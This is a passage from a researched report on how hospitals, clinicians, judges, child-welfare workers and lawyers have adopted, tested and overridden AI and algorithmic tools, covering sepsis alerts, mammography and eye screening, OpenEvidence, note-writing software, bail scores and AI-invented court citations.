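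The new model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that appeared within the next 12 hours. The right threshold also varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many cases or received far too many alerts. All four sites had tuned the model before using it. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

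Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan evaluation and almost three years after Epic released a replacement.

A risk score with poor accuracy can still help patients if people use it well. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, emergency staff saw Epic's sepsis warnings for some patients and not for others. Patients whose warnings were visible received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. MetroHealth would have rejected a useful tool if it had relied on an accuracy study alone. The alerts also went to pharmacists, who could speed up the antibiotics, and sepsis models tend to do better in emergency departments than on wards.

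### Automated eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but many patients skip the yearly eye exam that would catch the damage in time. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and issues a result without a doctor's review. Clinic staff take the photographs, and patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

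The program had far better evidence than CAD or the sepsis model did when hospitals adopted them. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients in ten primary care practices, the setting where it would be used. The program detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. In a later randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), everyone offered the automated exam during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. For screening, the higher completion rate may matter more than a few percentage points of accuracy.

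Medicare pays for automated retinal screening, yet few patients with diabetes have had it. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) reports 15,097 claims for the screening in a database of 11 billion billing records from 2018 to mid-2023. Nearly 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, so that is about one claim for every 2,000 of them. The database doesn't cover every patient, and use has probably grown since, but even ten times as many exams would be only about one for every 200 patients.

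Loss of income probably doesn't explain the low numbers. As Fooken and colleagues point out, a program that mainly reaches people who would otherwise go unscreened takes few paid exams away from eye specialists. It may even send them patients. Practical obstacles look more important. A primary care clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it, find time in a short visit and arrange follow-up, and it earns only a modest fee on a limited number of diabetic patients.

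### The Swedish mammography trial

Newer mammography software has done much better than CAD. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk exams and two read those with the highest scores, and they could see the software's findings. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every exam without AI, as is usual in European screening programmes.

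*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the full results for about 106,000 women. Of the cancers found at screening or before the next round, radiologists using AI caught 80.5% at screening, and pairs of radiologists without AI caught 73.8%. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. An interim report by Lång and colleagues (2023) had found that screening with AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

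The trial measured the whole arrangement, including how radiologists responded to the software, so it avoided the main weakness of the early CAD evidence. Its results apply better to Europe than to the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. An American hospital would add AI to one reader instead of replacing one of two, so it would save much less work.

Some European programmes started using AI before these results existed. Denmark's capital region introduced it into breast screening in November 2021. In Germany, radiologists at 12 sites could choose whether to use it from 2021 to 2023, and Eisemann and colleagues (2025) compared the results for 463,094 women. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but this is weaker evidence than a trial would give, because radiologists chose when to use AI. England decided in 2025 to run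 its own trial with nearly 700,000 women before any general introduction. English women will wait longer for AI screening than German women, but the trial will produce evidence about a programme that invites women less often than Sweden's does.

The trial later supported AI-assisted reading, which the Danish and German programmes had already adopted without the kind of evidence a strict gatekeeper would have demanded. American hospitals had taken a similar risk with CAD, which did not work as well as they had hoped.

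### What hospitals test before and after buying

Such purchases are now common among American hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the newest national survey, from 2025. They found that 69% used predictive AI, meaning models that estimate a risk or classify a patient, and 55% used AI to help interpret medical images. Generative AI was more common than either, and hospitals used it mostly to write clinical notes.

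The latest figures on testing are from the year before. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports what hospitals with predictive models said they checked.

| Hospitals that evaluated their predictive models in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| For bias | 74% | 57% |
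| After the model went into use | 79% | 58% |

When asked whether they had tested their models for accuracy, 15% of hospitals said they didn't know and about 3% said no. The head of information technology usually answered for the hospital, and a hospital where that person doesn't know whether the models have been tested is unlikely to act quickly on the results. Testing has become more thorough since 2023, when only 63% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy.

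These answers probably overstate how well hospitals screen. An evaluation could be anything from a glance at the supplier's figures to a full comparison with patient outcomes, and "at least some models" could mean one of twenty. The answers also don't show how many hospitals switched a model off after a bad result.

Hospitals may also lack people who can do the testing. Staff at Sahlgrenska, one of Sweden's largest hospitals, said they needed more in-house skill to test products and that regional purchasing units needed to understand the market better (Apell, Locher and colleagues, *Explaining the Slow Adoption of AI Innovations in Health Care*, 2026). *Barriers and How to Address Them* (2026), a guide for American teaching hospitals, describes a risk officer who has the authority to refuse a tool but lacks the technical background to evaluate it. Such an officer may well keep out bad tools,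 but would also keep out good ones.

### The supplier's influence on adoption

A hospital's choice of health record software strongly predicts whether it uses AI. In 2024, 90% of hospitals using software from Epic, the market leader, used predictive models, compared with 50% of hospitals using other suppliers. Part of the gap arises because large, wealthy hospitals tend to buy Epic. After adjusting for size, ownership, finances and other differences, Richwine and colleagues still found that Epic's customers were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI. Only membership of a multi-hospital system was associated with a larger difference, at 24 points.

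The surveys did not collect data on the quality of the evidence for each model, so nobody can directly compare the influence of that evidence with the supplier's influence. The ways hospitals use the models allow an indirect comparison. Chang and colleagues found that fewer than half of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to recommend treatments, and suggested that the risk of errors might be the reason more did not. But 53% of hospitals with models from their record supplier used AI this way, compared with 16% of hospitals whose models all came from elsewhere. If hospitals were deciding mainly on the risk of a wrong recommendation, the gap should be smaller. The figures are not adjusted for other possible differences between the two groups.

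A study of 2023 data, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, found that hospitals test suppliers' models less than their own. But Chang and colleagues found that customers of Epic, the market leader, were more likely than other suppliers' customers to report local testing. Money and staff could explain both patterns, because hospitals that can build their own models or afford the leading software can also afford analysts. Buying from Epic therefore doesn't seem to make a hospital careless about testing. Small and rural hospitals are the least likely to adopt these models, and those that do adopt them test them least.

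### Recalls of AI devices

Some AI tools that the FDA authorised were later recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial, which the usual route to clearance, 510(k) review, allows.

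Many devices that were never recalled also lack published clinical validation. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found none for 226 (43%) of 521 authorised AI devices, and only 22 had been through a randomised trial. The link between missing validation and recalls is therefore only suggestive, and it may partly reflect how widely a device sells. Publicly traded companies made about half of the 950 devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may cut corners to please investors, or they may have more customers to notice faults.

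About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. A hospital that waited a year after authorisation before buying any AI device, while others went ahead, would have avoided those 78 or so recalls. It would also have waited a year for the 890 devices with no recall. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the faulty devices did and how much good the others would have done, and a count of recalls measures neither. Many recalls only require a software update. Some faults, such as missing two-thirds of sepsis cases, may never lead to a recall, particularly if the FDA never cleared the model.

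### Does payment or convenience explain the spread?

One explanation for this record is that hospitals adopt a tool most easily when it comes with something they already have or when an insurer pays for it, and that the tool's accuracy makes little difference.

| Tool | What adopters had to do | Who paid | Best evidence | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD for mammograms | Add software to readings they already did | Medicare, from 2001 | No gain in accuracy | 60% of Medicare screening mammograms within five years |
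| Epic sepsis model, first version | Switch it on and choose a threshold | Epic gave credits for adopting its features | AUROC of 0.65 | Hundreds of hospitals |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | Switch it on and tune it locally | The same | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 | 731 hospitals within three years |
| Automated eye screening | Buy a camera and add a step to clinic visits | Medicare | 87% of disease detected, and more patients screened | About 15,000 claims by mid-2023 |
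| AI-supported mammography | Change how a screening programme assigns its readers | Public screening budgets | 80.5% of cancers found, against 73.8% | Parts of Denmark, Germany and other European countries |

Payment alone doesn't explain why some tools spread quickly, since Medicare paid for both CAD and automated eye screening but only CAD did. The amount of new work explains it better, because the three fastest tools all fit into software or readings that hospitals already had. The two versions of the sepsis model are the most informative pair, since the same supplier provided both to the same customers. Both spread to hundreds of hospitals, although one was far better than the other. Bundling helped the good version spread as readily as the bad one, so it makes adoption easier without favoring weak tools.

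Britain's experience with CAD also supports this explanation. British screening already used two readers, and radiologists there earned no extra fee for using the software. In a trial of about 31,000 women by Gilbert and colleagues (2008), one reader with CAD found 87.2% of cancers and two readers found 87.7%, with slightly more women called back in the CAD group. CAD could therefore have saved a great deal of radiologists' time, but the screening programme kept its two readers, even as CAD spread in the United States without improving screening there.

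Five tools are far too few to estimate selectivity reliably, and researchers know about these five because they were popular or well studied. But among these five, reliable tools were no more likely to pass the gates. The two weakest became routine in American hospitals, while the eye-screening program, which had some of the best evidence, barely spread.

### Tools that somebody stopped

Clinicians have sometimes kept out a poor tool. IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals in several countries as a system that could recommend cancer treatments. Ross and Swetlitz reported for STAT in 2017 that oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen first compared its recommendations with their own decisions, found that the two agreed in only about a third of cases, and dropped the project. The doctors were probably right to distrust the system, although the disagreement alone did not prove it, because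 internal IBM documents that STAT obtained the following year described examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. They tested it on cases they knew well how to treat, which took little time and put no patient at risk.

The University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the first Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because nurses reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable", according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. In the three weeks after 24 American hospitals each admitted their first COVID-19 patient, the daily number of sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient as before, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*.

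The nurses were complaining about a real fault, since most of the model's alerts were false even before the pandemic. Their complaint could not have covered the more serious fault, which was that the model missed patients, because a missed patient sets off no alert. Those cases were not counted until the 2021 evaluation.

The pause was temporary, and Michigan went on using the model even after its own researchers published that evaluation. According to Wong and colleagues, the university used the first version to trigger live alerts until it switched to the second in November 2024. By then, its researchers had published two studies showing how poorly the first version predicted sepsis.

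## AI tools that clinicians took up themselves

The nurses at Michigan could complain about the sepsis alerts, but only the hospital could switch them off. Clinicians have far more control over tools they open on their own phones. The best documented is OpenEvidence, an American service that uses large language models to answer clinical questions and cites research. It spread so quickly that slow adoption can't have protected patients much from its faults, and most of their protection had to come from the judgement of the clinicians who used it.

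### The growth of OpenEvidence

On 15 October 2026, *JAMA* published the first large study of its use, led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital. The study covered about 271 million questions from 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, doubling about every 80 days on average. The average user's questions rose from 18 a month to nearly 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). By June 2026, clinicians were sending roughly 28 million questions a month.

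The United States has about a million doctors, so more than half had tried OpenEvidence within two and a half years. The cancer-control practices that Khan and colleagues studied took about 15 years to reach 50% use, though asking a chatbot one question is a much smaller step than setting up a screening service. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Anupam Jena, the OpenEvidence study's corresponding author, contrasted the service with electronic health records, where adoption "only really occurred after government regulation".

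The researchers used a language model to sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose, and 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Among physicians, a third of questions were about treatment and management, 14.1% about drugs and 13.9% about diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. Such questions ranged from 35% of the total in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic. The emergency medicine figure is partly to be expected, since emergency doctors see every kind of patient. Physicians in their first ten years after graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers.

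Federal money supported the study, but three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its articles to the company (Jeannot, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). The licence covers 13 journals (Fierce Healthcare, *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*). These ties matter less than they would if the study had tested accuracy, because it only counted questions. It also didn't examine what happened to patients.

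### Usage logs and surveys

Researchers can use logs to measure what people did without relying on their memory, to track growth month by month, and to check a company's publicity. OpenEvidence told reporters in the spring of 2026 that roughly 650,000 US doctors, about 65% of the total, were actively using it, according to NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. The *JAMA* study found that only 556,200 physicians had asked it anything by the end of June. If physicians made up the same share of monthly users as of all users, about 410,000 were active that month, or about 40% of US doctors. The company's count may include accounts that the researchers left out.

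But these logs cover a single product, so they omit doctors who use ChatGPT instead. They also don't show why some doctors didn't use the product, or whether those who did followed its answers. Surveys can cover all of this, but they rely on volunteers and their memories.

The main independent survey, the American Medical Association's *physician ai sentiment report*, covers 1,692 physicians who answered in January and February 2026. It reports that 81% use AI at work, but this includes 9% who weren't sure what AI their practice offered, so 72% reported a specific use. Companies that sell AI tools to doctors run most of the other surveys. Doximity, a professional network for physicians, surveyed 3,151 of them in two waves, but EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026) notes that the sample wasn't designed to represent all US physicians. Vaidya's *Despite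 concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) describes a newer Doximity survey, published in November. Wolters Kluwer, which published *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, owns UpToDate, a reference service that competes with OpenEvidence.

| Source | What it measured | Result | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* study | Questions sent to OpenEvidence | 703,265 monthly users in June 2026 | Three authors work for the company |
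| American Medical Association | Physicians naming at least one use of AI | 72% in early 2026 | It publishes *JAMA*, which licenses content to OpenEvidence |
| Doximity, earlier survey | Physicians using AI in clinical practice | 47% in spring 2025, 63% the following winter | Sells AI tools |
| Wolters Kluwer | Doctors using AI several times a day | 10% in 2025, 38% in 2026 | Sells AI tools |
| Doximity, November 2026 | Physicians using AI daily | More than half | Sells AI tools |

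The surveys use different definitions, so their percentages don't form a single trend. But both companies that surveyed twice found a steep rise within a year, and a third company's logs show the same.

In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians rated validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body as important to adopting AI tools, while only 44% said the same about other physicians' use of a tool. Yet hundreds of thousands took up OpenEvidence without evidence that it improved patients' health. They may regard it as a search engine, which people don't generally expect to go through a trial. They may also treat its licences from leading journals as a kind of validation, although a licence gives the software access to articles without ensuring that it summarises them correctly.

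### A tool with one gatekeeper

OpenEvidence mainly had to satisfy clinicians, one of the six kinds of gatekeeper in the two NHS projects. It is free to US professionals, so purchasing committees and lawyers had no contract to delay. It runs in a browser, so IT staff had nothing to connect. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), doctors sign up with the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers, and drug and device companies pay for the service through advertising. US law also exempts some software from medical device review if professionals can check the basis for its advice.

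This is close to Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which a project rejected by one gatekeeper can still be accepted by another. A doctor who rejects the tool for good reasons protects only their own patients. One advantage is that a doctor who accepts a tool by mistake doesn't commit the rest of the hospital to it. But doctors deciding alone can't easily investigate questions a committee might have raised, such as whether advertisers influence the answers.

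Doctors' lack of resistance also fits Fooken and colleagues' model, since a tool that answers their questions saves them time without reducing their fees. They could start to resist if employers take the savings. In a Doximity survey, a fifth of physicians said AI had already raised expectations of their productivity, and more than 40% thought doctors should keep most of the savings from faster work (Hughes, 2026, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*).

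Clinicians in some places still face barriers to adoption. OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in the spring of 2026, according to Gesund.at, so doctors in Germany and Austria can't use it even if they trust its answers.

### Evidence of accuracy while use grew

There were few tests of OpenEvidence's accuracy, and their results varied widely. For *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries asked about ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. They were rating answers for their own study, which included only 80 evaluations. According to Boing Boing, OpenEvidence correctly answered fewer than 45 of 100 hard questions in an unpublished study from December 2025. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that the company's new Darwin model scored 100% on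 MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in September 2026.

Jeannot notes that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam knowledge, whereas physicians mostly want help with treatment. In the same month as the perfect score, pharmacists reported errors in the service's answers about medicines, including a dangerously high dose and misread research (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, 2026). These examples don't establish an error rate, but they show that answers with citations can be unsafe.

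Doctors choosing between OpenEvidence and a general chatbot had to rely on contested evidence. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* describes a comparison that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The researchers put 500 benchmark questions to OpenEvidence, UpToDate's AI and three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better. Peer reviewers objected that these models might have seen the benchmark answers in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians, drawn from a panel of 12, judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it. The general models did better again.

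OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Oermann stood by the study and its disclosures. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others couldn't reproduce the study because the researchers had released only some of the 100 questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, thought the physicians' rankings were among the most compelling results, but said such rankings would favour general models, which write more fluently.

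A later preprint found instead that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but the company had helped design and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports a similar case, in which Doximity's own research found that its dose-checking tool outperformed general models. The NYU comparison is more independent but already dated, because OpenEvidence has since released new models.

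None of these comparisons measured whether patients did better. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who directs AI programs at a medical research centre, told Spichak that nobody expects a reference work to affect outcomes. His point is fair for looking up a dose but less convincing for a service that doctors mostly consult about clinical decisions.

### Tools that write notes

Clinicians have also welcomed software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, although their employers usually buy it. One reason clinicians welcome it is the length of modern records. "Every chart is now the same size as 'Moby Dick,'" a physician said in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*.

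Randomised trials have found modest benefits. In a trial at UCLA by Lukac and colleagues (2025), 238 physicians used one of two products or neither. One product cut the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with the group without AI, while the other made no significant difference. Physicians reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors. A trial of 66 clinicians in Wisconsin by Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that those using AI were less exhausted and spent about half an hour less on paperwork a day. These trials mainly tested whether the tools help clinicians. A clinician who remembers the visit can correct a faulty draft more easily than they could spot a wrong answer about an unfamiliar disease.

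### Use without an employer's approval

A hospital may not know that its staff use an AI tool it hasn't bought. In a survey of just over 500 American health workers and administrators, published in January 2026 by the owner of UpToDate, 40% had come across an unapproved AI tool at work and 17% admitted using one. The 17% figure is probably too low, since people were reporting their own breaches. Many others work in places with no rules on AI. Yesil (2026) writes in *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* that physicians are adopting AI faster than health systems can write rules for it.

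Most attention has gone to privacy. In the American Medical Association's survey, 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provides. MaineHealth forbids staff to enter patient data into OpenEvidence, according to Boing Boing. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* warns that free access makes breaches by trainees especially easy to overlook.

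Unapproved use also makes errors harder to discover. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into its own record system. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations in five months. Voluntary feedback fell once use became routine, and the paper recommends automated monitoring to compensate. The hospital could monitor its assistant because it held the conversations and the patients' records in one system. When a doctor consults a chatbot on a phone, the company has the question but the hospital has the outcome, so neither can easily connect the two. Rules against entering patient data protect privacy but make this connection even harder.

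Gans's argument for early adoption depends on users discovering harms. When clinicians widely adopt a tool on their own, many patients are exposed to its faults, but the health system learns little about those faults.

### Patients who ask a chatbot themselves

Patients can bypass the profession. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Doctors hear about only some of this use. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so, and 29% had never had a patient mention it. Physicians were fairly comfortable with patients asking AI about medicines and side effects, but nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret pathology results.

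Those preferences have little practical force, because a professional body can lobby against autonomous software in hospitals but cannot control what people ask AI at home. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that in October 2026, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the association and five specialty societies said that portraying AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise.

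A professional between the chatbot and the patient may be useful even when the chatbot can produce the right answer. Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults written medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. The comparison also leaves out people who can't see a doctor soon, for whom an imperfect answer may be better than none.

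### Whether clinicians keep the tools that work

OpenEvidence responds to worries about its rapid spread by arguing that doctors are competent judges and have chosen well. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that in an independent study by Stanford and Harvard researchers, physicians picked its service more often than all other chatbots combined. It calls this "revealed preference" and says that a physician can judge an AI "within a handful of queries". It adds, "Physicians do not return to tools that fail them". According to Jeannot, 90% of OpenEvidence's users come back from one month to the next.

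Some evidence suggests that clinicians use these tools selectively. Doctors in radiology, orthopaedics and ophthalmology, where a text service has less to offer, use OpenEvidence much less than internists do. Experienced users also rely on it for some tasks more than others. Rodman looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general models, but told Spichak that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "crazy".

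But a few queries reveal little about a tool's accuracy. Suppose one tool answers 2% of questions wrongly and another 10%. The first will answer five questions in a row correctly 90% of the time, and the second 59% of the time. Over the 37 questions that an average physician user asks in a month, the second tool would have only a 2% chance of a perfect record, so a month should be long enough to tell them apart. This assumes that the physician recognises every error, and clinicians missed many in the experiments on wrong advice. They are likely to miss more on questions outside their specialty, where they most need help.

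Doctors can judge speed, clarity and convenience immediately, so those qualities probably influence their choices more than accuracy does. They also do not keep every tool that helps them. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors ignored a generative AI assistant that their health system had installed, even though burnout was lower.

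Young physicians, the heaviest users, may also be the least able to check the answers, because they have had less time to build up the knowledge that helped experienced clinicians catch errors in the experiments. Among early-career physicians, 35% told the American Medical Association that they worried about losing their own skills, compared with 21% of late-career physicians. Nonalgorithmic connects this worry with a brain-imaging experiment on 36 young adults, who soon lost any detectable trace of pictures they had just seen if they expected a reminder. Nobody has shown the same effect in doctors who consult AI.

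Whether rapid adoption has helped patients depends on what doctors would otherwise have done. If the alternative was a guess or a hurried web search, OpenEvidence may have prevented far more mistakes than it caused, and delaying it for years of committee review would have done harm. Doctors' continued use of it is some evidence that it works better than those alternatives day to day, but not that it avoids rare, serious errors. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, the average physician user would receive one about every 27 months, too rarely to notice a pattern. The whole service would give about 28,000 dangerous answers a month, and researchers who checked a few thousand answers could expect to find several.

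## Evidence from courts, child welfare and legal practice

Like doctors, other professionals must decide whether to trust a program's advice. American judges see risk scores when they set bail, child-welfare workers see them when someone reports abuse, and lawyers ask chatbots to find cases. Each of these fields has some record, mostly missing in medicine, of how well people rejected bad advice in real work.

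### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. A simple algorithm there adds up points for factors such as a defendant's age at first arrest and pending charges. It recommends detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges may override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, they overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

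By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, both called misconduct in the study. Researchers can therefore measure a judge's accuracy by the rate of misconduct among released defendants. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, researchers can't tell from the records which decision was right.

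The researchers got around this by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to defendants roughly at random within each shift. Judges on the same shift therefore see similar defendants, but some release far more than others.

1. The researchers took all defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. For each of the 62 judges, they plotted the misconduct rate among those the judge released against the share the judge released.
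2. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how often the whole group would commit misconduct if judges released all of them. For the defendants the algorithm would release, just over 80% of the total, the estimate was 13.8%.
3. They repeated this for other cutoffs, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases about 80% of defendants and has a misconduct rate of 16% does about 2 points worse than the algorithm.

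The comparison holds the release rate fixed, so it doesn't penalise judges for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm. It depends on the line being a good guide to defendants whom most judges detained, which is a fairly safe assumption here because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Without the rota, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

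Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The main findings were the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

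The best and worst judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so how often a judge overrode it didn't show whether the overrides were useful. Years of experience didn't predict performance, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

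### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a screening tool for its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate. The tool uses county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and gives each case a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

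For some time, a software fault made some of the tool's inputs appear as zero. Many scores were still right or nearly right, but others were badly wrong. Researchers could later recalculate the scores the tool should have shown, so the fault created something close to a field test of whether workers filter out bad advice. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

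Workers overrode wrong labels more often than correct ones. They screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory, a selectivity of about 1.2. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the 66% includes the mislabelled cases.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. If screening out a case counts as accepting its moderate score, they accepted roughly 70% of the scores that were not too low and 40% of the scores that were too low, a selectivity of about 1.7. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

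The workers took some account of the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated about the same share of reports as before, around 45%, but more of the high-risk ones and fewer of the low-risk ones.

In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from the one the tool should have displayed, but even the correct score is only a prediction. A better test is what investigators found when they visited the families. Among investigated families in the 11-to-15 range, they opened a case or provided other services for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had found families who needed attention. But nobody visited the families whose reports were screened out, so the study can't show how many children the workers missed.

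The workers may also have corrected for the fault without noticing it. They could hear the caller and open the original records, which still held the correct information. A worker who judged a family from those sources would often disagree with a wrong score without suspecting a software problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

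The county has since fixed the fault, so these results describe an early period of the tool's use. Cheng and colleagues (2022) later examined four years of the hotline's decisions and found a gap of 9 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children screened in. The gap would have been 20 points if the county had followed the algorithm alone. This is further evidence that the workers' overrides changed who was investigated, although it doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate.

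### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers can check an AI's output more easily than judges or call workers can, because they can look up a cited case in a legal database to see whether it exists. They also have a professional duty to check. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts have since repeatedly warned and punished lawyers for the same mistake.

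Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, mostly citations. The database grew from 712 cases (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 eleven months later, in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

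Many of these cases don't involve lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of Charlotin's database from 12 October 2026.

| American cases in the database | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 to date | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyers who received a professional sanction | 116 |

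These case counts can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If that number tripled while the number of cases rose by half, the error rate would have fallen by half. More cases involve self-represented people than lawyers, but that doesn't show that lawyers check more carefully, since the number of AI-assisted documents each group files is unknown.

The database also misses invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the court wrote about them. But Charlotin includes some cases where a court never confirmed that anyone had used AI. Many entries record only a warning.

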